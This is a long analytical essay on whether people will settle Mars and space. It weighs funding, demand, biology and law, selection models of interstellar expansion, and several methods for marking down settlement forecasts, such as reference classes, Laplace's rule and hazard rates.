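Fortune argued that SpaceX needed public investors because Starlink could not earn enough to pay for a supply chain to Mars. But those investors may want profits sooner than a Mars city could provide. SpaceX's main businesses are launches, satellite internet and AI, and none of them depends on a settlement. Musk has another award that depends on data centres in space, which could run without residents.

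Musk has unusual power to spend the money anyway. According to the filing, he was expected to hold about 82% of the votes after the share sale, so other shareholders could not easily stop him from subsidising a settlement. This makes private funding more likely than it was in the 1970s, but dependent on one man's preferences and lifespan.

Robert Zubrin, an engineer who has campaigned for Mars settlement since the 1990s, suggests that settlers could cover their costs by selling licences for their inventions on Earth. In his view, a shortage of workers would push them to develop better machines. The settlers might well be inventive, but investors could get many of the same inventions by setting similar problems for engineers on Earth, without paying to keep anyone alive on Mars.

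### Who would go?

In 2016 Musk wanted a ticket to Mars to cost about $200,000, roughly the price of an ordinary American house. In 2019 he was confident that moving there would one day cost less than $500,000, and perhaps less than $100,000, with a free return trip. At that price, he said, most people in rich countries could sell their homes to go "if they want".

The ticket would be only the first expense. Turyshev's example settlement needs about 1.8 tonnes of equipment per resident each year. If the settlers imported all of it at Musk's target of $140 a kilogram, freight would cost

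1,800 kg × $140 = $252,000

per resident every year, more than the original $200,000 ticket. Settlers could reduce the bill by making more of their own equipment, but only if they already had the factories.

Polls on space travel mostly measure interest in visits. In a 2018 survey by the Pew Research Center, 42% of American adults said they would definitely or probably be interested in orbiting the Earth in a spacecraft. The share was 63% among Millennials and 27% among Baby Boomers and older people. A single survey can't show whether the young will lose interest as they age. The question also didn't include a price or the possibility of never coming home.

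Mars One, a Dutch venture that promised one-way trips to Mars, came closer to testing whether people would move. In 2013 it announced that more than 200,000 people had applied, but only a few thousand, about 1% to 2%, had paid the small fee and completed an application. Even they had risked little, because the company, which went bankrupt in 2019, had no spacecraft.

A city of a million would need only about one in 8,000 of the people now alive, so low average interest would not rule it out. It would be harder to find that many willing people who can also pay, have useful skills, pass the medical tests and will still want to be there ten years later. Their partners and children would also have to want it, or at least put up with it.

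### *A City on Mars* and its critics

Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, began researching their book *A City on Mars* (2023) as enthusiasts for space settlement and ended up sceptical. They think its supporters have concentrated on rockets and neglected biology, life support and law. They also think settlement will take much longer than Musk expects, though they don't argue that it is impossible.

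Reproduction is a major worry for Mars settlement, because we can learn little about pregnancy or childhood there from astronauts' months in orbit. Researchers would need to raise several generations of animals in reduced gravity before a responsible parent could judge the risk. Robots and better AI might help run those experiments, but researchers would still have to wait for the animals to grow up.

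Some advocates accept this point, including Al Globus, who has worked on designs for orbital settlements. He favours rotating habitats close to Earth, which could provide normal gravity and so remove much of the uncertainty about children's bones and muscles. But settlers would have to build the surface they live on as well as their houses.

The advocates have a better answer on radiation. NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 0.64 millisieverts a day on Mars's surface, or about 230 a year. An astronaut living in the open would reach NASA's career limit of 600 millisieverts in about two and a half years. Zubrin replies that settlers can cover their homes with soil, which would greatly reduce the dose. The Weinersmiths accept that shielding works, but point out that people would then spend most of their lives underground, which is a problem for forecasts that people will want to live on Mars.

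Closed life support is further from being solved. In 1991, eight people began a two-year attempt to live on the food and air produced inside Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona. Oxygen fell from 21% to about 14% of the air, and the managers had to pump more in. Supporters can fairly reply that the crew grew most of their own food, and that a settlement could use machines and stored oxygen where Biosphere 2 relied on soil and plants. The Weinersmiths reply that such experiments are cheap compared with a Mars mission, yet governments and companies have run very few of them.

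The legal dispute is about ownership. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, and the Weinersmiths fear that a rush for the few best sites on the Moon could cause conflict on Earth. Advocates point to a 2015 American law that lets companies own the resources they extract, and to the Artemis Accords, an American-led agreement whose members accept that the treaty allows this. Neither gives settlers ownership of the land they live on, which families might want before moving to space permanently.

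The Weinersmiths would rather spend several decades on the research and then send a large group at once. Musk usually answers that the chance to settle Mars may not last, because a civilisation can lose the ability to go. The history of Apollo partly supports him, since after the last crew came home in 1972, more than fifty years passed before anybody flew to the Moon again.

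## Would someone settle space even if most people did not want to?

Someone might, because a settlement needs only a small number of willing people, provided that they can pay for it and nobody stops them. This is the best reply to doubts about whether future people will want to settle space. Some supporters go further and argue that those who expand will eventually outnumber those who stay at home, so the wishes of today's majority hardly matter. If they are right, this would take centuries or millennia, and machines may be more likely than people to do the expanding.

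### A minority that keeps growing

Anyone who predicts that nobody will expand into space has to assume that every group able to do so will choose not to. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, think this unlikely. They list space enthusiasts, some religious groups, people who want to spread happy lives across the universe, and criminals or oppressed people trying to escape as groups that might want to go. As a civilisation gains more energy, smaller groups become able to leave.

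A willing minority could also become a majority by having more descendants. Suppose 1% of a population wants to settle space and doubles every 50 years, while the other 99% only replace themselves. The 1% has to multiply 99-fold to catch up, which takes about 6.63 doublings:

6.63 × 50 ≈ 331 years.

| Years from the start | Willing group's share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 4% |
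| 200 | 14% |
| 300 | 39% |
| 400 | 72% |
| 500 | 91% |

Nobody in this example changes their mind. The Amish have grown in much the same way, doubling about every twenty years, though they are still only about 0.1% of Americans.

The example assumes that the settlers can afford to keep growing. To double every 50 years, they would need roughly three surviving children per woman, which is above the average in almost any rich country. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, far more than any plausible first settlement. If 1,000 settlers grew at the same rate and the rest of humanity stayed the same size, they would become the majority in about 1,150 years.

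The example also assumes that children inherit their parents' willingness. Suppose instead that the group doubles every 50 years, but a tenth of its members then lose interest in expanding and from then on only replace themselves. The willing become a majority after about 415 years instead of 331. If a quarter lose interest each time, the willing never become a majority. But those who lose interest needn't return to Earth, so the settlers and their descendants would still outnumber everyone else after about 480 years.

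Finally, the settlers can succeed only if nobody is able to stop them. Even without opposition, they would eventually run short of room, because their population would keep doubling at a steady rate while the speed of their ships limited how fast they could reach new space. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) calculates that a population growing by 1% a year and spreading at a twentieth of the speed of light would reach this limit after about 7,000 years, only 15 light-years from Earth.

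### Hanson's race between the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Robin Hanson, 1998) models how selection might change space settlers. In the model, a colony grows at an "oasis", such as a star, then launches "seeds" to found colonies at other oases. Colonies differ in what they want and are free to act on it. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it.

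The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next oasis is

G = R ÷ (C × A),

where R is the resources it has available for seeds, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. A colony with 1,000 units of resources and seeds costing 10 units can launch 100. If one in twenty survives, it founds five new colonies.

That colony could hurry by launching earlier, before it had built up as many resources, or by sending its seeds farther and accepting more losses. It might then found only three colonies, but their inhabitants would be ahead of everyone else and could claim the next empty oases. Others could overtake them by hurrying even more. The race stops speeding up when each frontier colony founds only one successor on average, because a lineage that hurried any more would die out.

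After enough generations, the settlers at the frontier are therefore those who travel at the fastest speed they can sustain, whatever the first settlers wanted. Hanson expects those who fall behind to try to catch up rather than build lasting civilisations, if they keep their ancestors' preferences. He compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, because settlers in a hurry would ignore resources that take a long time to exploit.

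Hanson starts with colonisation already under way, so his model gives no reason to expect a first settlement. In the cases he could solve, colonists do best to wait until growth at home slows, because resources invested there will produce more seeds later. He suggests that settlers whose preferences selection would favour will not leave the solar system until economic growth, which has accelerated over history, starts to slow. He also assumes that technology no longer changes, and admits that the start of colonisation needs a model in which it does.

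### Resources for almost any goal

Another argument, which doesn't depend on selection, is that almost any goal gives people a reason to collect resources from space. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Whether people want to cure diseases, build cathedrals or defend themselves, more energy and matter would help, and nearly all of both lies beyond Earth. The Sun alone gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as people now use. If this is right, a forecaster doesn't need to know people's particular tastes. Armstrong and Sandberg take the argument to an extreme, suggesting that a civilisation with no use for other galaxies might occupy them to stop a rival from using them.

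But a useful resource may not be worth its price. Sunlight in the Sahara could serve many purposes, yet people collect very little of it. O'Neill's colonies would have faced the same problem. Space resources become more attractive as cheaper ones run short, and how soon that happens depends on growth. If energy use rose by 2% a year, it would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 460 years, compared with about 1,800 years at 0.5%.

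Some goals also need few resources, and some conflict with collecting them. Someone who wants a quiet life in her village gains little from a mine on an asteroid, and someone who wants Mars left untouched would oppose mining it. Even people who want the resources may not want to live near them. North Sea oil workers stay on the platforms for a few weeks at a time while their families remain on land. The resource argument therefore supports forecasts of mines, power stations and staffed bases better than forecasts of settlements.

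### What it would take to reach other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg ask how far a civilisation could spread if it wanted to. They assume that people will eventually be able to automate any task and do anything that nature does, including making machines that copy themselves. They think self-copying machines and artificial intelligence could plausibly be available within the next few millennia.

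Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and make more panels, which power more mining, and take Mercury apart in about 31 years. The panels then orbit the Sun and power a launcher. In one version, the launcher sends two fusion-powered probes to each of 760 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light, using about six hours of the Sun's output.

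The six-hour figure depends on each probe carrying only a 30-gram machine that could build everything else from local material when it arrived. Armstrong and Sandberg also consider a 500-ton machine, based on a much more conservative design from 1980. Launching probes with these heavier machines would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is a short time by cosmic standards but too long for any human project.

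Dust in space could also make the plan fail. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light must set out for one to reach the most distant target. That number grows exponentially with the amount of dangerous dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 740 trillion.

These claims are about what humanity could do. Armstrong and Sandberg don't predict that people will carry out this exact plan, and they think humanity is unlikely to focus so completely on one goal. They use a separate argument about motives to suggest that somebody would try something similar.

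Their plan also weakens Hanson's argument. Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection can favour the hastiest over many generations. Probes that fly straight to distant galaxies might leave only two steps between the original civilisation and its last colony, in which case the founders' wants would matter much more. *Space races* draws the same contrast but notes that the long-distance plan isn't designed for maximum speed, so competition might still change how settlers behave.

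### Colonies that lose interest

Selection can't keep working if the descendants of settlers stop expanding. Geoffrey Landis modelled this possibility in *The Fermi Paradox* (1998), named after the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations when even slow expansion should have filled the galaxy by now. He assumed that ships can travel only a limited distance and that each colony develops its own culture, which founds further colonies with probability P and otherwise never expands. Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" XV* quotes him as expecting both kinds of culture because colonisation is very expensive and the benefits are far in the future.

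Whether expansion continues depends on P and on the number of neighbouring stars within reach. On a cubic grid, each star has six neighbours, including the one its settlers came from. If the other five were always empty, P would need to be above 0.2 for each expanding colony to produce more than one other on average. But settlers often find that someone has already arrived, which raises the threshold to about 0.312, according to *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (2014). Expansion always stops below this threshold, because colonies that don't want to expand surround those that do. Above it, expansion can continue indefinitely but leaves pockets of empty stars.

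Landis used a P of one-third, just above the threshold, but nobody can measure the real value. Wiley's main objection is that Landis makes each colony's decision permanent. When Wiley let colonies die out or occasionally change their minds, settlers eventually got through the barriers and filled the grid. Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) describes another simulation in which most of the large empty regions filled in over time, which also counts against Landis's explanation.

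These objections are persuasive over millions of years, because a barrier would have to last the whole time, but they are much less useful for forecasting the next few centuries. If the people of a Mars settlement lose interest in 2150 and someone else tries again in 9000, this would be a short interruption in Wiley's model, but a forecast of a growing Martian population in 2200 would still be wrong.

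The apparent absence of aliens is some evidence that expansion isn't the usual result of advanced technology. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that civilisations from about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. But we would also see no aliens if technological civilisations hardly ever arise. Since nobody knows how common such civilisations are, we can't infer from their absence how likely our descendants are to expand.

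### Empty places on Earth

Antarctica is a more direct test of the idea that somebody will settle any place people can reach. It has air, normal gravity and plentiful ice, and planes can get there in a few hours. People first spent a winter on the mainland in 1899, yet nearly everyone there is still on a temporary posting, and only about a dozen children have been born on the continent.

Supporters of space settlement can point out that the law discourages settling Antarctica. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bars new territorial claims, and a later agreement bans mining. But governments found these restrictions easy to accept partly because so few people wanted to live in Antarctica. The seabed has attracted even fewer residents. In the 1960s, French and American crews lived in underwater habitats for weeks at a time, but no families moved there afterward.

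Deserts are a better precedent for settlers. Most remain nearly empty, but the population of Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, rose from about 48,000 in 1950 to almost 2.3 million in 2020. It grew mainly because people moved there for jobs and cheap housing, with air conditioning to make the summers bearable. Migration can increase a population much faster than births can, but it requires a steady supply of people who prefer the new place to their old home. The selection argument was supposed to show that settlement could happen without such a supply.

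Uneven settlement may be normal even over very long periods. *Persistence solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects* notes that cities are spread very unevenly across Earth, and that in some simple models of diffusion a given site may never receive a visitor, even in infinite time. Antarctica and the seabed show that billions of people with varied tastes can leave a reachable place almost unsettled for decades. But people have been able to live in those places for only a century or less, so these examples can't refute an argument about the next thousand years.

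### Could someone forbid it?

A government could most easily prevent settlement before it began, because large rockets leave from known sites and are hard to hide. Hanson (2008) argued that our descendants' behaviour depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, warns that arguments like his could delay or prevent human life in space.

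Enforcing a ban becomes much harder after people leave. In a 1998 mailing-list discussion of his model, Hanson noted that the effort needed to catch settlers who get ahead of the rest rises roughly exponentially with their lead. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast expected people to become too spread out to coordinate, and suggested that we might want to agree beforehand on some things that should hold for all our descendants.

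A ban would also have to last. If an authority had a 1% chance of losing control each year, it would have about a 4% chance of lasting the 331 years in the selection example. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, it would have about a 72% chance of lasting 331 years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. A permanent ban is therefore unlikely unless the authority is far more stable than any government so far. But a ban lasting a century would be enough to make most current forecasts wrong.

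### People or machines?

Selection favours whatever spreads fastest, which may be machines rather than people. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a ship carrying human couples, life support and a factory, but expect it to weigh thousands of tons and to have social problems that a 30-gram machine would avoid. Human settlers also carry only part of their home population's genetic diversity. Reactor's *The Fermi Paradox, Percolation, and Inbreeding* (2026) gives an example in which each colony keeps 90% of the diversity of the one before, so the tenth has about 35% of the original. Stored eggs and sperm might solve this problem, which machines would not have.

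Wiley cites estimates that self-copying probes could fill the galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years. He also suggests that the distinction between probes and settlers would disappear if a civilisation's population became computerised. Whether such beings would count as people is a philosophical question, but most people who would buy a ticket to Mars have something else in mind. If machines with no people in them filled the galaxy, Hanson's predictions about expansion would be fulfilled, but there would be no space settlements as defined here.

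| Argument | Conclusion it supports | Likely time span |
|---|---|---|
| A few willing groups are enough | Some people may try to settle, if they can pay | Decades to centuries |
| Faster growth makes a minority the majority | Settlers' descendants may outnumber everyone else | At least several centuries, probably more than a thousand years |
| Almost any goal needs resources | Someone will use resources from space, perhaps only with machines | Whenever they become cheaper than resources on Earth |
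| Hanson's race | The fastest expanders, human or machine, will hold the frontier | Many generations of travel between stars, so thousands of years or more |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's engineering | Machines could reach other galaxies | Millennia to develop the technology, then millions or billions of years to travel |

Of these arguments, only the argument that a few willing groups could settle space gives much support to a forecast of people living on Mars by 2060. Those groups would still need someone to fund the settlement for the decades before it could support itself.

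## How far should a settlement forecast be marked down?

A few determined groups could make a forecast of space settlement come true, but that doesn't tell us how likely it is. A forecaster can estimate the probability by comparing the forecast with similar cases, lengthening its schedule, counting the years in which nothing happened, or estimating how long its assumptions will last. For the claim "a self-sustaining settlement off Earth exists by 2076", these methods give probabilities from about 4% to 98%, depending on the inputs. The high probabilities depend on inputs that don't suit such a difficult project, and about 5% is easier to defend.

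### Start from similar cases

People usually predict by thinking about the case in front of them. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, proposed a correction. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds its average outcome, makes an intuitive estimate for the particular case, judges how predictable such cases are, and then moves the estimate toward the average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average).

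Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. The forecaster should use the average if ρ is 0, meaning the predictions are worthless, and keep the intuitive estimate if ρ is 1, meaning they are perfect.

In their example, an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books sell 4,000 on average. The editor thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. A rough value for ρ is twice that share minus one, or 0.6, so the corrected estimate is

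4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

Suppose an enthusiast gives the 2076 settlement a 40% chance. She expects to be right 60% of the time when judging which of two fifty-year forecasts is more likely to come true, so ρ is 0.2. The formula was designed for quantities such as sales, and applying it to a probability is a stretch, but it shows how much the result depends on the reference class.

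| Reference class | Base rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dated plans and forecasts for people beyond low Earth orbit | 1 in 7, or 14% | 19% |
| Rail passenger forecasts that were within 20% of the truth | 16% | 21% |
| Road traffic forecasts that were within 20% of the truth | 50% | 48% |
| Attempts by isolated countries to make everything they need | About 4% | 11% |

The first class contains President Kennedy's promise of a Moon landing by the end of the 1960s, which NASA kept, and six failures. Three are the RAND experts' dates for a Moon base, for flights past Mars and Venus, and for a Mars landing. The others are the American targets of 2020 and 2024 for returning to the Moon, and Musk's 2024 date for people going to Mars. The sample is tiny and hand-picked, and some of the failures had the same cause. One success in seven is 14%, which is probably too high for a settlement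 forecast because every event in the class would have been easier than founding a self-sustaining settlement.

The transport data are much better. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues compared forecasts with actual traffic for 208 projects in 14 countries. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports that rail lines carried 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast on average, while road forecasts were too low about as often as too high. Costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail and 20.4% for roads, according to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), and the cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

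However, these projects all got built. A planner can use their record to decide how far to cut a passenger forecast, but not to estimate how likely a proposed line is to be built. A forecaster could use the rail figures to cut a predicted Martian population of a million to 486,000, but that would still be far too high if nobody had gone. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2013) recommends reference classes for planning railways and roads, where there are plenty of comparable projects, but the same classes may not suit a city on Mars.

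New settlements in hostile places seem a closer comparison, but they also give conflicting answers. The ancestors of the Inuit in the Arctic and the Polynesians who settled remote islands made nearly everything they needed. Unlike space settlers, they had air to breathe and animals to hunt, so they didn't need modern industry to stay alive. The isolated countries that Handmer described are therefore more relevant, and their dozens of attempts at complete self-sufficiency all failed. If "dozens" means 24 and the next attempt succeeded, the success rate would be 1 in 25, or 4%. But most of those countries could give up and trade when self-sufficiency became too expensive, so they may not have tried as hard as settlers would.

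Kahneman and Tversky recognised that a broad reference class offers more data but may have little in common with the case being forecast, while a narrow one may contain too few cases to show the full range of outcomes. They also thought that long-range forecasters never have directly relevant data. Open Philanthropy later found the record of such forecasts hard to score.

The correction also leaves much of the enthusiast's optimism in place. With a base rate of 4%, her 40% guess contributes 8 of the 11 percentage points in the corrected estimate. If she had guessed 10%, the estimate would have been about 5%. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically tested their procedure. It works best when the forecaster has a record from which to calculate ρ, which nobody has for fifty-year forecasts of settlements.

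### Stretch the schedule

Another approach is to accept the plan but not its date. If similar projects took *k* times as long as planned, then

corrected date = starting date + k × planned duration.

Brooks gives the example of Falcon Heavy, a large SpaceX rocket. The company announced it in 2011 and expected to fly it in 2013, but it first flew in 2018. Two years had become seven, so *k* was 3.5. Applying this to Musk's estimate of more than twenty years for a Mars city gives

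2026 + 3.5 × 20 = 2096,

which is twenty years too late for the claim.

A single ratio gives a date, but to get a probability we need to know how often projects have slipped by a given amount. A twenty-year plan will be complete by 2076 if it takes no more than 2.5 times as long as promised. The table gives this ratio for five space projects.

| Project | Promised duration | Actual or currently expected duration | k |
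|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Heavy's first flight | 2 years | 7 years | 3.5 |
| Starship's first orbit | 6 months | 7 years | 14 |
| SpaceX cargo on Mars | 5 years | 14 or 15 years, if it lands in 2031 or 2032 | About 3 |
| American return to the Moon, planned in 2004 | 16 years | 24 years, if it happens in 2028 | 1.5 |
| Dragon capsule on Mars | 2 years | Cancelled | None |

Only the return to the Moon has a ratio below 2.5, which suggests a 1 in 5 chance. Even that ratio depends on a landing that hasn't happened yet.

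The ratios may not transfer to a longer schedule. An engineer who promises something in six months can easily take 14 times as long, but applying that ratio to a twenty-year plan would put the city 280 years away. The ratios may also be too low for a settlement, because they come from rockets and landings. Brooks expects a technology to arrive sooner if engineers can build on things that already work. SpaceX's reusable rockets drew on decades of experience with engines, steering fins and vertical landings. For hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger capsules travelling through tubes, engineers would have to develop almost everything, including stations, seals and a way to rescue people from a stuck capsule. They would also have to develop much of a self-sustaining settlement from scratch.

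Forecasters who guess at a slippage factor tend to make it too small. Kahneman and Tversky explain that people stay too close to the original date and underestimate the chance that at least one of many small risks will cause a delay. If ten independent problems each have a 10% chance of occurring, there is a 65% chance that at least one will occur.

A ratio calculated from past projects avoids these mistakes. But stretching a schedule still assumes that the project will eventually finish, unless the forecaster also counts abandoned projects. No multiplier would have made the forecasts of a private plane for every prosperous family correct. And when a Mars landing is still forecast to be five or six years away after nine years of waiting, it's not clear that a fixed amount of work remains to be multiplied.

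Brooks avoided the problem in 2018 by giving only the earliest plausible dates for Mars. He expected cargo to arrive no earlier than 2026, people to use that cargo no earlier than 2032, and a first "permanent" colony no earlier than 2036. We can use these dates to reject impossible schedules, but not to estimate how likely a colony is by 2076.

### Count the years without a settlement

The French mathematician Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success next time is

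(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

It is as if we had seen one extra success and one extra failure before we started counting.

No year so far has produced a settlement, so *s* is 0. After *n* empty years, the chance that the next year will also be empty is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). To find the chance of *m* more empty years, we multiply:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

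The chance of a settlement within those years is one minus this, which is

m ÷ (n + m + 1).

If we start counting in 1969, when people first landed on the Moon, 57 years have passed without a self-sustaining settlement. The chance of one in the next 50 years is therefore 50 ÷ 108, or about 46%.

That is surprisingly high for something nobody has come close to doing. It is high because Laplace's rule starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year. Someone using it in 1969 would have been 91% confident of a settlement within ten years. The failures since then have lowered the estimate, but the optimistic starting point still raises it.

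Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, had the same problem when estimating how soon AI could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. He let the forecaster choose a more sensible chance for the first year. If it is 1 in *N*, and we keep Laplace's one imaginary success, the chance for the next year after *n* failures is 1 ÷ (N + n). Over the next *m* years it is

m ÷ (N + n + m − 1).

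Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's answer again. If *N* is 100, the chance of a settlement by 2076 is 50 ÷ 206, or about 24%.

The table shows how the result changes with the first-year chance and the starting date.

| Start counting in | 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903, when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published a theory of space rockets | 29% | 18% | 11% | 4.3% |
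| 1969, first Moon landing | 46% | 24% | 12% | 4.5% |
| 2002, founding of SpaceX | 67% | 29% | 13% | 4.7% |
| 2026, if nobody has seriously tried yet | 98% | 34% | 14% | 4.8% |

Nothing in the history of spaceflight makes any one of these starting dates correct. With Laplace's rule, the choice of date can move the answer from 29% to 98%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000, the date hardly matters, because we would expect 57 failures anyway. The answer depends almost entirely on the first-year chance we chose.

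A first-year chance of 1 in 100 still seems too high. It implies an even chance of success within 99 years, so someone using it in 1969 would have given a self-sustaining settlement an even chance by 2068. Davidson found that 11 major scientific and technological efforts took a median of 75 years, but this is weak support for 1 in 100 because all of those efforts succeeded. He allowed for this by suggesting 1 in 300 as a more conservative figure. His preferred range for AI was from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A self-sustaining settlement probably belongs near the bottom of that range, because it needs new industry, a healthy next generation and people willing to stay, as well as new technology.

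Laplace's rule has another flaw, which Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate with earthquakes. After ten years without one, a seismologist who treats the decade as a single trial gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. A colleague who treats each year as a trial gives 48%. The evidence is the same, so the answers should be too. They propose that after *T* years without an event, the chance of *t* more years without one should be

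1 ÷ (1 + t/T).

This formula gives the earthquake a 50% chance, whatever the unit of time. It gives the settlement a 47% chance of success by 2076, almost the same as Laplace's 46%, so counting in years isn't the main reason the figure is high. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula also works poorly when we have good reason to expect a long wait and have been watching for only a short time.

The assumption that every year has the same chance is also unrealistic. With the 1 in 100 prior, the chance of a self-sustaining settlement in 2027 would be about 0.6%, even though nobody could build one in a year. If nobody could finish one before 2050, only the 26 years after that count, which lowers the 24% to 14%. But if a settlement was also impossible between 1969 and 2026, those years aren't evidence about later ones, and leaving them out raises the figure to 21%.

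Effort may be a better basis for a forecast than time. Davidson's central estimate for AI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when he counted researchers' work instead of calendar years, because the amount of work was growing. The same argument could raise a settlement forecast, since rockets fly far more often than they did in the 1980s. But most of those flights launch satellites, so they shouldn't be counted as attempts to found a settlement.

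### Ask how long the assumptions will last

A forecast of settlement relies on certain things staying true, for example that someone keeps paying and that nobody finds an easier way to get the same benefits. Suppose there is a constant hazard rate *r*, the chance per year that these assumptions fail. The chance that they still hold after *t* years is

exp(−rt),

where exp(x) means the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*. At 2% a year, the assumptions have a 37% chance of lasting 50 years.

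Their survival doesn't guarantee a settlement, and their failure doesn't quite rule one out. If *H* is the chance that they hold, then

chance of settlement = (chance if they hold × H) + (chance if they fail × (1 − H)).

Suppose the chance of a self-sustaining settlement by 2076 is 25% if the assumptions hold and 3% if they fail. The overall chance is then about 11% at a hazard rate of 2%, and about 24% at a rate of 0.1%.

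Nobody knows the right hazard rate, so we need to average the chances of survival under the possible rates, rather than the rates themselves. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, for example, it would be a mistake to use the average rate of 1.05%.

| Years ahead | Survival at 0.1% | Survival at 2% | Average of the two | Survival at a constant 1.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 37% | 66% | 59% |
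| 100 | 90% | 14% | 52% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 37% | Almost zero | 18% | 0.003% |

A single constant rate would have to be 0.65% to give the 52% at 100 years, but only 0.17% to give the 18% at 1,000. The effective rate falls toward the lower of the two possibilities because survival is evidence of a low hazard. If the assumptions were still intact after a century, the chance of the lower rate would have risen from 50% to 87%. In the same way, we would worry less about a hundred-year-old company closing next year than about a new one.

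The economist Martin Weitzman proved a general version of this for interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). He showed that when the long-run rate is uncertain, we should average the discount factors, which are the present values of a future dollar under each possible rate. Over a long enough period, the higher rates reduce the dollar's present value so much that the lowest rate determines nearly all of the average.

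In the same year, Peter Sozou applied similar reasoning to the risk that a promised reward never arrives. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, explains the calculation. Instead of two possible rates, Sozou allowed every rate above zero and treated high ones as progressively less likely, following an exponential distribution with average *k*. Averaging the survival chances over this distribution gives

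1 ÷ (1 + kt).

*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the same derivation. If *k* is 2%, the chance of survival is 50% after 50 years and about 5% after 1,000. A hazard known to be exactly 2% would give 37% after 50 years and practically zero after 1,000. Sozou's effective rate keeps falling toward zero because he allowed rates arbitrarily close to zero.

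These results apply only if the uncertain rate persists. If the rate jumped randomly between 0.1% and 2% every year, the good and bad years would mostly cancel out, and the survival chance would be close to that for a constant 1.05%. Weitzman makes a similar point about interest rates that return to a known average. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), which used two centuries of American interest rates, also found that the effect depends on today's rate being strongly linked to later rates.

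Neither result is a reason to value later people or benefits less. In the settlement example, exp(−rt) only lowers a probability. Weitzman was studying time discounting, but he took uncertain interest rates as given and asked how to combine them, so his formula can't show whether we should discount future lives at all. A forecaster who has already lowered the probability for a risk shouldn't also discount the benefits for that risk.

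For 2076, the average survival chance of 66% gives about an 18% chance of settlement. But even the higher of the two hazard rates looks too low for space plans. The funding that the 1964 panel expected and the energy growth that O'Neill relied on both disappeared within about a decade. If assumptions like these have an even chance of failing every ten years, the hazard rate is about 7% a year. At that rate, they have a 3% chance of lasting until 2076, and the chance of settlement falls to about 4%.

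The right markdown depends on hazard rates that nobody has measured, and it depends on them more the further ahead we look. If we give a 10% chance to the hazard being exactly zero, the estimated chance of survival will stay above 10% for ever. The hazard may also change over time. If a plan depends on one rich founder, the risk of losing its funding will rise as he gets older.

### Doubt can raise a probability

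It would be wrong to conclude that more doubt always means a lower number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is only correct if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

A report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance in that case, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

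The same reasoning applies to a sceptic who argues that a settlement by 2076 has only a 1 in 10,000 chance. Suppose we think her argument is 90% likely to be sound, and would put the chance at 10% if it isn't. The overall chance is then

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 1%,

or about a hundred times her estimate. Now suppose an enthusiast argues for 95%, and we give his argument a 60% chance of being sound. With the same 10% fallback, his forecast drops to 61%. Doubt about an argument moves us toward what we would believe without it, which may be higher or lower. It makes little difference if the argument's answer was already close to the fallback.

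A 10% chance of a flaw in the sceptic's argument is plausible, because mistakes are common even in careful work. Ord and his colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. An argument about what people will do in fifty years can fail in many more ways than a statistical calculation.

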